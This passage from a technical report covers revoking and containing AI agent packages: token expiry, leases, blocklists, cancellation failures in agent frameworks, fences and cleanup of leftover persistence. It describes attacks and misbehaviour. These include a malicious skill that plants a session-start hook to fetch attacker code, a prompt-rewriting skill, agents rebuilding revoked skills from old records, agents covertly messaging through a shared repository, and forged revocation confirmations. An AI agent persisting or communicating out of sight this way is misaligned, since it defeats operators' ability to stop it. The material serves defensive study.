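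Suppose the add-on receives a self-contained access token at 14:00 that lasts an hour, and the operator has the add-on's refresh token cancelled at 14:05. The add-on can't obtain another access token, but the mail service will accept the existing one until 15:00. To end access sooner, the issuer would have to tell the mail service not to accept that token, and the 2013 standard leaves the method to each provider. *Federated Computing as Code (FCaC)* (2026) similarly concludes that when services verify credentials for themselves, withdrawing one early requires either separate revocation data, which each service stores, or credentials that expire quickly.

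A success code from the server does not prove that a token was cancelled, because under the standard the server returns the same code for a token that was never valid. If the operator submits a damaged copy of the token from its records, it will receive a success code while the real token continues to work. If the server reports that it is unavailable, the operator must assume that the token still exists and try again.

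A marketplace can use this method only for tokens it obtained itself, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT's apps. If the mail service issued the token to the publisher, the server will refuse the marketplace's request, so the user or the mail service has to withdraw the approval.

Companies that manage identities for AI agents have similar gaps. Okta, which sells login and access systems to businesses, says its kill switch for agents is manual, so suspicious behaviour does not trigger it. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the linked application and the associated authorization server. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but its existing ones work until they expire unless the administrator also revokes them. Okta plans to add automatic triggers. Until then, it advises customers who need a fast response to set up their own alerts and written instructions.

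*Agent Lifecycle*, GDP Labs' documentation for another identity system, states that existing tokens remain valid until they expire, even after an administrator suspends or revokes an agent. It recommends short-lived tokens. With either product, an administrator who uses the kill switch during a theft should also revoke the tokens where possible, and otherwise assume that the theft can continue until the last token expires.

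### Status checks and leases

Immediately before a package acts, a status check determines whether it is still allowed to. When the invoice add-on tries to send a file, the runtime or the receiving service contacts the operator and goes ahead only if the package is still active. Surapani and colleagues recommend deciding permission at every tool call, because permission granted at the start of a task may not be appropriate later.

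Checking for revocation before every action stops a revoked package at its next action but produces a lot of traffic. If 100,000 installations each take 200 actions a day, the operator has to answer 20 million checks a day, or about 230 a second on average. The operator also learns when every user's agent is active.

Under a lease, the package stops unless the operator renews its permission to run. The runtime receives a signed lease with an expiry time and requests a new one well before the old one expires. After a revocation, the operator refuses to renew the lease. A device that can't contact the operator can't renew either, so its copy also stops when the lease expires.

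*SoK* (2024), a survey of digital identity systems, notes that short-lived credentials cannot provide immediate revocation, and that shortening their lifetime means more renewals for the issuer. A short lease also makes the operator's outages more serious, because the package stops for every user if the servers are down for longer than the lease lasts. Firefox add-ons stopped in a similar way when Mozilla's certificate expired.

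The runtime shouldn't rely only on the device's clock, since malware could set it back to extend the lease. It can also measure how long the package has been running since the last renewal.

Leases work for subagents too. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an existing design called Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, in which a subagent needs regular proof that the agent above it is still active. If the proofs stop, the subagent loses its authority within a limited time, even if the operator hasn't found it.

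| Method | Speed when the device is online | When the device is offline | Privacy | Server load | Does it need an honest host runtime? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Minutes to hours | No effect until it reconnects | Good; every device downloads the same list | Low | Yes |
| Pushed order | Seconds | No effect until it reconnects | The operator needs an address for each installation | Moderate; devices must stay reachable | Yes |
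| Cancelled token | Immediate if the service looks it up; otherwise at expiry | Still ends access to outside services, but not to local files | The issuer already knows about the connection | Low | No |
| Status check | Next action | The package stops or relies on an old answer | Poor; the operator sees when the package acts | High | Only if the runtime does the checking |
| Lease | Up to the length of the lease | Stops when the lease lapses | The operator sees each renewal | Moderate | Yes, unless an outside service checks the lease |

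An access token with an expiry time is a kind of lease that the outside service enforces. It therefore helps against a dishonest runtime, which could ignore every order in the table that depends on the runtime to carry it out.

### How browsers and code editors disable extensions

Firefox, Chrome and Visual Studio Code can all disable extensions that people have already installed. In each case, the company that runs the marketplace also makes the program that loads the extensions.

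| Program | What happens to an installed extension | Can the user keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox | The browser disables a blocked add-on | Only if the block is soft |
| Visual Studio Code | The editor uninstalls a malicious extension and prevents reinstallation | No |
| Chrome, malware | The browser disables the extension | The user can remove it or hide the warning |
| Chrome, withdrawn by the developer or for breaking the store's rules | The browser shows a warning in its settings | Yes |

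Users cannot override Mozilla's hard blocks but can override its other blocks, although its *Add-ons Blocking Process* says that they cannot override any block. Microsoft's blocklist also covers extensions with a vulnerable dependency, according to its *Extension runtime security*. Forced removal is easy for users to understand, but it can destroy evidence, as deleting a Copilot agent can. Extensions for Microsoft's editor have the same permissions as the editor itself, so a malicious one could start a separate program before the removal order arrives.

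Google withholds Chrome's warning while a developer has time to fix a possible violation or appeal, and clears it automatically if the problem is resolved. In one case in August 2026, Google seems to have done more than warn users. Android Authority (2026) reported that GoFullPage, a screenshot tool with more than 11 million users, disappeared from the Chrome Web Store and stopped working for some users, who saw an alert that it was unsafe. Its developer said the cause was a copyright complaint, not a security problem. A revocation order to a host runtime should therefore include the reason, so that the runtime can respond differently to a legal dispute than to stolen passwords.

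### When a status check fails

If a runtime can't find out whether a package is still active, it has to either allow or block the package. Web browsers faced the same choice with certificates, the files that websites use to prove their identity. An issuer can revoke a certificate early, for example after somebody steals the website's private key. For many years, browsers could check for revocation by querying the issuer through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).

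Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* uses "hard fail" for rejecting a certificate whose status is unknown and "soft fail" for accepting it. Soft fail gives little protection against an attacker who controls the connection, because the attacker can block the status query. Hard fail prevents this but makes every website depend on its certificate issuer's servers. Helme's *Let's Encrypt to end OCSP support in 2025* notes that website owners were unwilling to accept this dependence, and that OCSP also caused major problems for Mac users.

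Answering the queries also took a lot of computing resources. Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate issuer, was answering about 12 billion a day, according to Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP*. It closed the service on 6 August 2025. Its notice *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (2025) gives privacy as the main reason, since each query could reveal which website somebody was visiting. Let's Encrypt had stopped putting the service's address in new certificates three months earlier, so every certificate that relied on the service had expired by the time it closed, according to *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* from ISRG, the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt.

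Two other methods have largely replaced these queries. Firefox now downloads a compressed list of all revoked certificates and checks it on the device. Mozilla's *CRLite* says this reveals nothing about the user's browsing, and Mozilla puts the download at about 300 kilobytes a day. Issuers can also use certificates that expire within days, which industry rules have allowed since March 2024.

Agent marketplaces can combine soft fail and hard fail. A runtime can check a downloaded blocklist and let a package keep running on its last known status until its lease lapses, then block it. The time allowed can depend on the action. For the invoice add-on, a status from the previous day may be recent enough for matching invoices, while sending files outside the company could require a new check.

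### An order to 100,000 devices

Suppose the invoice add-on is installed on 100,000 devices, and 5% of them can't reach the marketplace when the operator revokes the add-on. The operator publishes a blocklist that devices download once an hour. The mail service issues self-contained access tokens that last an hour, and the host runtime requires a 24-hour lease.

Also assume that the operator needs 10 minutes to publish the new list and that a device needs five minutes to apply it. In the worst case, the offline devices renewed their leases just before losing contact.

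| Time after the order | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | The mail service cancels the refresh tokens |
| 10 minutes | The operator publishes the new blocklist |
| 60 minutes | The last access token expires |
| 70 minutes | The last online device downloads the list |
| 75 minutes | The last online device stops the add-on |
| 24 hours | The last lease on an offline device lapses |

Delays within one method add up because each step waits for the one before it. The blocklist takes up to 10 + 60 + 5 = 75 minutes. The tokens are being cancelled at the same time, so the 60 minutes for that do not add to the total. An online device loses access to mail within 60 minutes and to local files within 75 minutes, and the revocation is complete on that device once both are cut off.

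If two methods block the same kind of access, only the faster one matters. An online device has both a blocklist and a lease protecting its local files, and the blocklist stops the add-on first. An offline device has only the lease. The general formula is

total exposure = the maximum, over all routes, of the fastest control on that route

where a route is one kind of access on one device, and each control takes the sum of its own steps. Here the slowest route is local files on an offline device, so the total is 24 hours.

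The order of the steps also matters. Suppose the operator didn't contact the mail service and relied on each runtime to delete the refresh token when it received the blocklist. The add-on could get a new access token just before the 75-minute mark and copy it to another computer, where the token would work for another hour. The total delay would then be 135 minutes for an online device and 25 hours for an offline device that could still reach the mail service.

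The small offline group also accounts for most of the exposure. Online devices run the add-on for 45 minutes on average, or about 71,000 device-hours in total. The 5,000 offline devices could add up to 120,000 device-hours if all of them kept running it for the maximum of 24 hours. A pushed order that stopped every online device within a minute would cut the online total to less than 1,600 device-hours but would not change the 24-hour maximum. Reducing the lease to six hours would cut the offline total to 30,000 device-hours and the maximum to six hours, but would require at least four times as many renewals.

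Some offline devices will be switched-off laptops, which are harmless until someone turns them on. The runtime should download the blocklist at startup before it loads any packages. Otherwise, a laptop with a few hours left on its lease could run the add-on before receiving the revocation.

### When the control service falsely confirms an order

All these times apply only if the operator's systems send the order. In *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026) studied what happens when those systems don't. A Byzantine fault is one in which part of a system may do anything, including give false answers. They tested SAGA, a system in which a central service registers agents and decides which of them may contact each other. An attacker who controlled part of that service could discard a user's request to revoke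 an agent and return a confirmation, so the user would have no reason to try again.

One defence is to test the service from outside. An auditor registers a harmless agent, revokes it and then tries to reach it. If the attempt succeeds, the service has not carried out the revocation. The expected time to discover a fault is

δ / [1 − (1 − αq)^m]

where δ is the time between rounds of tests, m is the number of tests in each round, α is the probability that the service misbehaves on any one request, and q is the probability that a test detects it. If the service discards 1% of revocations and the auditor makes one perfectly reliable test an hour, the first failure will take about 100 hours to appear on average. With a test every minute, it will take about 100 minutes.

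The formula assumes that the attacker treats the auditor like any other user. A malicious publisher who had broken into a marketplace would have no reason to treat them alike. They could discard only the revocation orders against their own package, and every test the auditor ran with another agent would succeed.

Laws and colleagues also tested two defences inside the service. A monitor compared incoming requests with the resulting changes in the database and detected every attack they introduced. It kept about 95% of the original system's throughput on the most common requests, compared with 85% for outside testing. The strongest defence required several copies of the database to agree on each change. It needed four copies to tolerate one controlled by an attacker, and it reduced throughput to about 1% of the original. That is far too slow for everyday requests, but an operator could use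 it only for revocations, which are rare.

### Confirmation from the point of enforcement

A revocation can also fail without an attacker. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides delivery into six stages. The examples show how these stages might apply to the invoice add-on.

| Stage | Evidence for the invoice add-on |
|---|---|
| C0: Issuer committed | The operator's database contains the revocation |
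| C1: Queued | The order is waiting in the delivery system |
| C2: Transport acknowledged | The employer's server replies that it has received the order |
| C3: Persisted | The employer's server has saved the order |
| C4: Gateway enforced | Every laptop and gateway confirms that it now refuses the add-on |
| C5: Effect prevented | Mail and file records show no later action by the add-on |

The researchers tested this with eight gateways and two intermediate servers, each of which passed orders to four of the gateways. In some runs, they blocked the connection between one server and its gateways. The server still acknowledged and saved every order, but the orders didn't reach its gateways, and 112 of 225 attempted actions took effect. When the researchers restored the connection, the gateways refused all 225. The figure of 112 depends on how the actions were divided between the gateways,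 so it doesn't show how often such failures happen in practice.

A repeat of the test used an AI agent that chose its own actions. When the gateways enforced the revocation, the agent made 31 further calls, and all failed. When the revocation order stopped at stage C3, the agent made 344 calls, which changed files or database records 145 times.

Evidence from the first four stages looks the same in these two situations, so the operator should require a receipt from each runtime and gateway, with the installation number, the order's serial number and the time of enforcement. A dishonest runtime could send a false receipt, so the operator also needs independent evidence, such as the mail service's own record of requests. Only one of eight test cases was a completed revocation, but a rule based on receipts alone misclassified five of the others as complete. Adding evidence about the actions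 themselves removed all five errors.

Missing receipts should also trigger another attempt by a different route. In Liu, Yu and Zhang's experiments, the sending system treated an order as delivered once the intermediate server acknowledged it, so the system stopped offering the order to devices that checked for new orders themselves. A backup channel that relied on the same delivery status would not have fixed the problem.

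The researchers also simulated 1,000 gateways and blocked the operator's route to 20% of them. Pushing revocation orders and repairing failures by an independent route let through about 0.9 unauthorised calls per gateway, compared with about 51 when the gateways regularly checked a shared log. This method needed eight messages per gateway instead of six. With half the routes blocked, it still let through fewer than two unauthorised calls per gateway, but it needed 9.5 messages per gateway, which exceeded the limit the researchers had set in advance.

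For the 100,000 devices, the operator could publish separate counts of installations that have confirmed the revocation order, those whose lease has lapsed without a confirmation, and those whose status it doesn't know. The counts would exclude copies without an install record and tasks that the add-on had handed to another service before the order arrived.

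## Stopping work that is already under way

A revocation order may reach an agent halfway through a task. It can stop a payment only if it takes effect before the payment service accepts the request. Cancelling the task is often not enough, because agent software can report a cancellation while the work continues in the background. A fence is more reliable because it checks for permission just before an action takes effect. But if other agents have already read faulty output, stopping the agent that produced it won't stop them from acting on it.

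### One payment, from request to effect

Suppose a later version of the invoice add-on can also pay suppliers, and the operator revokes it while it is paying an invoice.

| Time | Event | What a stop order arriving just afterwards can do |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:00 | A user asks the add-on to pay the invoice | Prevent the payment |
| 14:02:04 | The model requests the payment tool | Prevent it, if the host runtime refuses to start the tool |
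| 14:02:05 | The tool starts preparing the payment | Prevent it, if the tool notices the cancellation or a fence blocks the request |
| 14:02:07 | The tool sends the request | Prevent it, if the payment service itself refuses |
| 14:02:08 | The payment service accepts the request | Nothing; somebody has to ask for the money back |
| 14:02:09 | The add-on marks the invoice as paid | Nothing; the task is finished |

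*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) uses the term "commit point" for the moment after which a tool can no longer undo an action by itself. In this example, the commit point is 14:02:08. If a stop order arrives in the following second, the supplier has the money but the company's records still list the invoice as unpaid.

Cancellation often fails in the three seconds before the commit point. Agent frameworks, the software libraries used to build agents, often run a slow tool on a worker thread, which runs alongside the main program. When somebody cancels the task, the main program stops waiting for the thread but usually can't interrupt it. The user sees "cancelled" at 14:02:06, and the thread sends the payment a second later.

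A timeout is an automatic cancellation after a set time, so it can fail in the same way. It can also lead to a second payment if the agent treats the first attempt as failed and tries again.

### What MCP and A2A promise

MCP, the standard that connects agents to tool servers, treats cancellation as a request. According to Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), a server that receives a cancellation request should stop work and send no reply. It may ignore the request if the work has already finished or can't be cancelled. The program that sent the request should ignore any reply that arrives later. During a revocation, that reply could be the only message showing that a payment went through, so the host runtime should log late replies even if the agent never sees them.

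Longer jobs can use a separate extension, in which the server returns a task number and the client checks on progress. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the server must acknowledge a request to cancel, but it "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may continue to show as "working" and then end as "completed". The client may delete its records of the task as soon as it requests cancellation. An operator should not allow this during a revocation, because the operator needs the task number to find out what happened. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, the July 2026 revision removed the command for listing tasks, so a runtime that loses the number can't look it up that way.

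A2A (Agent2Agent) is a standard for agents that give tasks to one another. Google released it in April 2025, and version 1.0 became final in March 2026 (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* says that the server will try to cancel a task but that "success is not guaranteed". A2A gives an operator slightly more information than MCP does. The server returns the task's updated state, or an error if it is too late to cancel, and the client can list the tasks that are still running.

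Products that use A2A may offer less. Agno's *Cancel Agent Task*, documentation for a platform that runs agents, says the platform can't cancel tasks on remote agents. Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for Google's cancel command, tells developers to expect no more updates about a cancelled task if the agent supports cancellation. The lack of updates isn't evidence to an operator that the agent made no payment.

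### Khan's tests of six frameworks

In July 2026, Khan tested whether six open-source frameworks actually stop a tool when they report that they have. He wrote a very small program for each test, with no AI model, because the framework handles cancellation and a model would only make the results less predictable. The tool wrote a log entry instead of taking a real action such as a payment. Khan cancelled the run, or let a deadline pass, while the tool was working. A framework failed if the log entry appeared after it had reported the stop. He set this criterion before running the tests, and he got the same results in at least three separate computing environments.

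The table shows when the action still took effect. Asynchronous code pauses at marked points while it waits for something, such as a reply from a server.

| Framework | Cancelled, tool on a worker thread | Cancelled, asynchronous tool | Deadline passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Took effect | Stopped | Took effect |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Took effect | No result | Stopped |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Took effect | Stopped | Took effect |
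| OpenAI Agents SDK | Took effect | Stopped | Stopped, or refused to set a timeout |
| CrewAI | Took effect | No result | Took effect before the timeout was reported |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Not applicable | Took effect | Took effect |

Each of the six frameworks had at least one setup in which an action went through after a reported cancellation. The programming language made a large difference. Python can deliver a cancellation to asynchronous code at the points where the code pauses, so the tool stops there. JavaScript can't interrupt equivalent code, and LangGraph.js acknowledged the cancellation while the tool kept running. A developer who moves a payment tool from asynchronous code to a worker thread could lose the ability to cancel it without any visible sign.

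OpenAI's framework avoids one of these failures by rejecting timeouts on tools it can't interrupt. The developer gets an error while building the agent, instead of a false report once it is in use. CrewAI also avoids the false report, but the user has to wait past the deadline until the tool finishes, so the timeout doesn't help someone trying to prevent a payment.

Khan also tested Temporal, which companies use to run long tasks reliably. Temporal delivers cancellations through the heartbeats that a task sends while running. A task that sent heartbeats received the cancellation and stopped, but the same task without heartbeats carried on and took effect after Temporal had reported it cancelled.

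These tests show that the failures can happen, but not how often. Khan found two public user reports of similar problems, one about a LlamaIndex workflow that ran to completion after a cancellation or timeout. LlamaIndex had passed his timeout test, so a pass does not guarantee that a framework will always stop the work. The frameworks have since released new versions, which may behave differently.

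Preventing new work after a stop is a separate problem from stopping work already under way. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) checked his own desktop program for running agents against a list of 30 requirements. The program passed a test that no new tool or model request starts after a stop, but it failed the full requirement on stopping. An operator should therefore test a runtime's stop button with real tools, including slow ones, before relying on it.

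### A fence at the point of effect

A fence doesn't need to interrupt the tool. Khan's version, SoundGate, is a small program that runs outside the agent framework. Leaving aside actions that need a person's approval, it works as follows:

1. Before acting, the tool sends SoundGate a number for the agent's current run and a name for the action, such as "pay invoice 4471".
2. SoundGate refuses if somebody has cancelled that run. It also refuses if it has already released the same action in that run, which prevents a retry from paying twice.
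3. Otherwise, it records the action and releases it.
4. The tool acts only if it receives the release.

A worker thread that keeps running after a cancellation can still prepare its payment, but SoundGate refuses the request when it arrives. In Khan's tests, this blocked the late actions in all six frameworks. SoundGate can also save its decisions to disk, and its record of cancelled runs survived when Khan killed and restarted the program. A tool that can't reach SoundGate must not act.

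A fence can't recall an action it has already released. If the fence releases a tool's payment at 14:02:06 and the stop order arrives at 14:02:07, the payment goes ahead unless the payment service refuses it. The closer the fence is to the commit point, the shorter the period in which a stop order can come too late. The best place for the fence is the payment service itself, and a service that checks whether a token is still valid before each payment already has a fence.

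A marketplace would also need to change what SoundGate checks. SoundGate blocks individual runs, so if the operator cancelled the add-on's current run, a user could start another one with a new number. To block the add-on itself, the operator would have to include the package and version in each request and have the fence refuse every request from a revoked version.

### Every action must pass through the fence

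Khan's guarantee holds only if every action passes through the fence, a condition security engineers call complete mediation. One payment tool mistakenly left outside the fence breaks the guarantee, because payments made with that tool are not checked.

Adding the check to a tool is easy. Khan's connecting code takes 22 lines in Python and 42 in JavaScript, and it required no changes to the frameworks. Finding every tool that can act on the outside world is much harder, especially in a large program that uses other people's code. Khan wrote a scanner that looks for unprotected tools, but it misses those that a program selects while running and those inside third-party libraries.

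The operating system can enforce the condition more strictly by preventing the tools from connecting to anything except the fence. A forgotten tool then fails with an error on first use, which is inconvenient but safe. Khan tested this with the five Python frameworks, and the operating system refused the unprotected connections in each. In a real system, the fence or a program beside it would have to send the payment, since the tool could no longer reach the payment service.

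Network restrictions don't cover actions inside the computer, such as changing a file that another program acts on. Khan used separate restrictions to block file writes, local connections between programs, and shared memory. An agent that needs to write files must then have permission to write to specific folders.

SoundGate added very little delay in Khan's test. An agent based on GPT-4o completed 20 customer-service tasks from a public benchmark with SoundGate and 20 without it. SoundGate released all 20 changes the agent tried to make. The checks took a median of 1.1 milliseconds and at most 3.3, while the tasks took a median of about 37 seconds. The delay would be longer if SoundGate ran on a distant server, and 20 changes are too few to rule out occasional wrong refusals.

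For a package on a user's laptop, the maker of the host runtime would have to provide the fence, though a marketplace could require one as a condition of listing.

### When other agents have already read the output

Suppose the invoice add-on writes a wrong bank account number into the company's supplier list, and a separate payment agent reads the list. Revoking the add-on doesn't stop the payment agent, which has its own valid permission and no indication that the number is wrong. A fence that checks only for revoked packages would let its payment through.

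Zhan, Forough and colleagues (*AIRLOCK*, 2026) built a system for this problem and tested it in November 2026. In one test, a planning agent gave a smart-home assistant a schedule containing an error. The assistant read the schedule only once, at the start, but the error stayed in its memory and affected all its later work. A separate automation agent controlled two other devices without using the schedule. The alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work, when it had typically already sent seven faulty commands to a lamp.

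The table shows what happened with each response, averaged over five runs. The lamp column counts only commands after the alert.

| Response to the late alert | Faulty lamp commands | Answers based on the faulty schedule | Commands from the unaffected automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the planner's output | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the planner's whole team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
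| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock, pausing affected agents | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, blocking only dangerous actions | 0 | About 33 | 10 |

Blocking the planner had no effect when the alert came after the assistant had read the schedule. When the alert came before then, blocking the planner prevented every faulty command, and all 45 answers were correct. Stopping the whole team protected the lamp even after the late alert, but it also shut down the assistant.

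Airlock did no better than this when it paused the affected agents, because the assistant was one of them. With the narrower setting, the assistant kept answering questions, but from a faulty schedule. After the late alert, the assistant gave no correct answers, whichever response was used. Airlock therefore improved on only one of the other responses that protected the lamp: blocking all device commands, which also stopped the unaffected automation.

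A narrow stop helped more in a second test, where language-model agents prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar that contained one false booking. Both Airlock settings prevented all wrong lamp commands and announcements after the alert. When the error entered through the main planner, pausing the affected agents left all six user questions unanswered. Blocking only those agents' lamp commands and announcements let the assistant answer five of the six correctly, because only one question concerned the room with the false booking.

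### How records of who read what narrow the stop

Airlock runs a program on each computer that passes messages between agents and records what each of them reads and writes. After an alert, it starts from the faulty output and follows these records forward. A task v is affected if it produced the original fault, or if it read something from an affected task u after u became affected:

time v read from u ≥ time u became affected

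Suppose the invoice add-on writes the wrong account number at 14:00 and the payment agent reads it at 14:05. A reporting agent that read the payment agent's output at 14:03 is unaffected, but one that read it at 14:10 has to be stopped or checked. An operator may need this rule, which is based on the flow of information, as well as Liu, Yu and Jiang's rule for subagents, which is based on grants of access.

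Airlock can then pause every affected task, or calculate the least disruptive set of blocks that separates the affected tasks from the actions that matter. For the payment agent, it might withdraw permission to pay suppliers but let it continue answering questions about old invoices. The calculation counts a block only if it can arrive in time:

current time + 50 milliseconds + expected delivery time < time of the action

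With the default delivery estimate of 400 milliseconds, a block can prevent a payment due in one second but not one due in 300 milliseconds. Airlock would have to stop the earlier payment another way, such as with a block on a computer it can reach sooner. When Zhan and colleagues added a four-second delay to the network, a version that ignored these deadlines let a faulty action through in one of 12 runs.

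Airlock was also compared with the stop controls in A2A and LangGraph. Cancelling only the faulty agent through A2A prevented all later faulty actions in 12 of 42 runs. Cancelling everything worked in all 42 but kept none of the unaffected work that the fault had put at risk. Both Airlock settings worked in all 42 and kept a median of 83% or 100% of that work, although the difference could easily be due to chance. LangGraph can also return a workflow to a point before the fault and run it again. This contained the fault but repeated 25 outside actions, which could have meant paying invoices twice if those actions had been payments.

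### Where these records fall short

The records are useful only if they cover every route agents use to share information. Zhan and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, in which agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used a shared software repository as a message board. An operator that recorded only direct messages between agents would have missed these messages.

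Airlock also needs the location where the fault began. In 36 test runs, Zhan and colleagues gave the system only a later symptom and had it start from the source it ranked most likely. It ranked the symptom first and the true source second every time, so it started from the symptom. This was enough in 27 runs, where everything harmful came after the symptom. In the other nine, the original fault had also reached a separate branch of the work, and faulty actions continued there.

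The system can also stop more work than necessary. Unless an agent declares which inputs it used, Airlock treats everything the agent received as used. An agent that received the supplier list but never read the wrong entry would still count as affected.

A more serious limitation for a marketplace is that Airlock is designed for agents that make mistakes or act on bad data, not for agents that try to evade it. A malicious package could look for a route that Airlock doesn't monitor. Airlock also can't correct what an agent has already stored in memory or undo actions that have taken effect.

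Airlock doesn't yet work at a large scale. The central program that collects the records had trouble with more than about ten agents on three computers. In a test with 63 agents, the records arrived up to 91 seconds late, and only one of 22 runs avoided faulty actions after the alert. Airlock did report that it couldn't confirm containment, and it kept its existing blocks in place. A marketplace with thousands of users would need a separate system for each company, which would also avoid sending the marketplace records of what everybody's agents read.

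### Complete, abandon or compensate

A successful stop can leave a task half finished. If the operator revokes the invoice add-on while it is paying a batch of 40 invoices, and only 22 payments are correct and fully recorded, somebody has to deal with the other 18.

| State when the add-on stopped | Invoices | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Payment accepted but not recorded | 1 | Complete: mark the invoice as paid |
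| Payment not yet sent | 15 | Abandon: return the invoices to the queue for a person to check |
| Payment sent to the wrong account | 1 | Compensate: ask the bank to return the money |
| Request sent but no reply received | 1 | Find out what happened before choosing |

Completing a task makes sense when the important part has already happened and stopping would leave the records wrong. If nobody marks the first invoice as paid, an employee may pay it again the next day. Completing the task should not include any new payments, because the operator no longer trusts the add-on's judgement.

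Abandoning work is usually safest before the commit point, although it can still have drawbacks, such as a late fee from a supplier. If the operator has only suspended the add-on, the remaining invoices could stay on hold for a few hours until the review ends.

Compensation is a new action that tries to reverse the effect of an old one. It can fail. For example, the recipient of a wrong payment may already have withdrawn the money. Some actions can't be reversed at all. If the add-on has emailed a confidential attachment to a stranger, the company can only warn the people affected and ask the stranger to delete the attachment.

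Guessing is most dangerous for the payment that got no reply, because sending it again could pay the supplier twice and abandoning it could leave a real payment unrecorded. Somebody should look it up at the payment service by its original reference number. If it has to be sent again, it should carry the same reference, so that a service that checks for duplicates can reject the second request. SoundGate compares actions only within the same run, so it would not catch this duplicate if the new attempt belonged to a different run.

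A fence can leave an action with several steps unfinished. With many card payments, a business first reserves the money on the customer's card and collects it later. If the fence blocks the add-on between these steps, the money stays reserved. Cancelling the reservation would release the money, but the fence will also block that request if it comes from the cancelled run.

The cleanup therefore needs its own identity and permissions. It could be done by a person, or by a separate program that can look up payments and cancel reservations but can't make new payments. The company whose money is involved should decide what happens to each transaction, since a marketplace has no authority over its customers' bank accounts. Before approving a package, the marketplace operator can ask the publisher to list each action the package can take and how to reverse it. If an action can't be reversed, that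 is a good reason to require a fence.

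## Removing what can restart a revoked agent

Revoking a package does not remove everything it set up. The invoice add-on might have scheduled a nightly search for new invoices, saved instructions in the agent's memory or given another agent access to the shared folder. Background persistence is anything left behind that lets a revoked agent act again. Some of it is on the user's device and some is on other companies' servers, so searching one computer will not find all of it.

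### What can outlive a package

Two entries in the table have similar names. An agent hook is a command that the host runtime runs automatically at a certain moment, such as when a session starts. A webhook is a web address that an outside service contacts when something happens, such as when an email arrives.

| What can survive | Where to look | Ordinary use | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled jobs | The operating system's scheduler and the agent's own | Checking for invoices every night | Downloads code each time it runs |
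| Startup entries | Login items, background services, command-line startup files | Starting a local tool server | Missing from the release record |
| Agent hooks | The agent's settings for the user and for each project, and any scripts they call | Preparing a project for work | Contacts an undeclared server |
| Stored memory and instructions | Memory files, standing instruction files, saved conversations | Remembering a supplier's new name | Tells the agent to reinstall the package or hide something |
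| Detached processes | The list of running programs and their network connections | Converting a large file | Keeps running after the agent closes |
| Webhooks | Settings of the mail, payment and code-hosting services | Announcing a new invoice | Sends data to an unknown address |
| Queued tasks | Job queues and lists of failed tasks awaiting a retry | Paying an invoice on its due date | Created shortly before the revocation |
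| Subagents | The install record and the companies that host them | Reading PDFs | Has access that its task doesn't need |
| Delegated credentials | Each service's list of connected apps and keys | Reading the mailbox | Used from an unfamiliar location |
| Copied packages | Project folders, plugin caches, backups, shared repositories | Sharing a skill with colleagues | The same files under another name |

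Most of these are ordinary features, so finding a hook is not evidence of an attack. Anthropic suggests using hooks at the end of a Claude Code session to clean up, record statistics or save the session's state. Tenable, a security company, lists legitimate uses of hooks at the start of a session, such as loading credentials and checking tool versions.

Service names are not much help in deciding what to remove. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) describes malware that installed a background service called "GitHub Token Validity Monitor", which could pass for a programmer's tool. An investigator learns more by checking which program created the service entry, what the entry runs and whether the release record mentions it.

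When the operator revokes a package, ordinary jobs and malicious implants both have to stop, but they need different responses afterwards. If the invoice add-on created a declared nightly job, disabling it is enough, and somebody can turn it back on if the operator reverses a suspension. If the add-on hid a program that downloads code, the whole device may be compromised.

A host runtime could make the search much shorter by recording every job, hook and subagent under the package's installation number as the package creates it. It could also make each job check the package's lease before running. Neither measure would cover jobs that a package creates outside the runtime, as some early ClawHub skills did.

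### A skill that runs without being invoked

One of the real malicious skills in MalSkillBench, project-init, kept running the attacker's code after a single use. Guo and colleagues found that its setup script added a command to Claude Code's settings file that downloaded and ran code from the attacker's server whenever a session started. The attacker could therefore change what ran in later sessions, even if the user never invoked the skill again.

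Deleting the skill's folder would not have removed the command, because the command was in the settings file. Searching the operating system's scheduler would not have found it either. An investigator has to check both the settings file and any scripts it points to. Anthropic's documentation shows these scripts in a separate hooks folder within the project.

Check Point Research points out that anyone who can change a shared code repository can use its project settings to add hooks that run on every collaborator's machine. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project when they open it, but Li and colleagues describe a flaw, since fixed, that let hooks run before the question appeared. If one member of the finance team cleans their laptop but leaves the hook in the shared repository, they may download it again.

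Only 12 of the 703 real skills that Guo and colleagues collected mainly targeted the agent's goals, identity or instructions. In one, a script rewrote the agent's prompt so that the agent would serve the attacker's project and spread it to other agents. Such changes are hard to spot because they are ordinary text. Li and colleagues note that an agent can't tell whether the user or a skill wrote an entry in its standing instructions.

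### Rebuilding a skill from leftover records

An agent may also recreate a revoked skill without any hidden command. Suppose the operator deletes the invoice add-on's skill, but the agent still has the record of a conversation in which it followed the skill step by step. When somebody asks it to match invoices, it could find that record and write a new version of the skill, including the fault that led to the revocation.

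In *OBLIVION*, Shan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could regain revoked skills in a simulated workspace. They removed skills from the agent's list but left traces in old conversations, archives, memory or tool descriptions. Without a defence, the revoked skill came back in all 88 test cases. These cases were designed to make rebuilding possible, so the result shows that removing a skill from the list is not enough, but it doesn't show how often agents rebuild skills in normal use.

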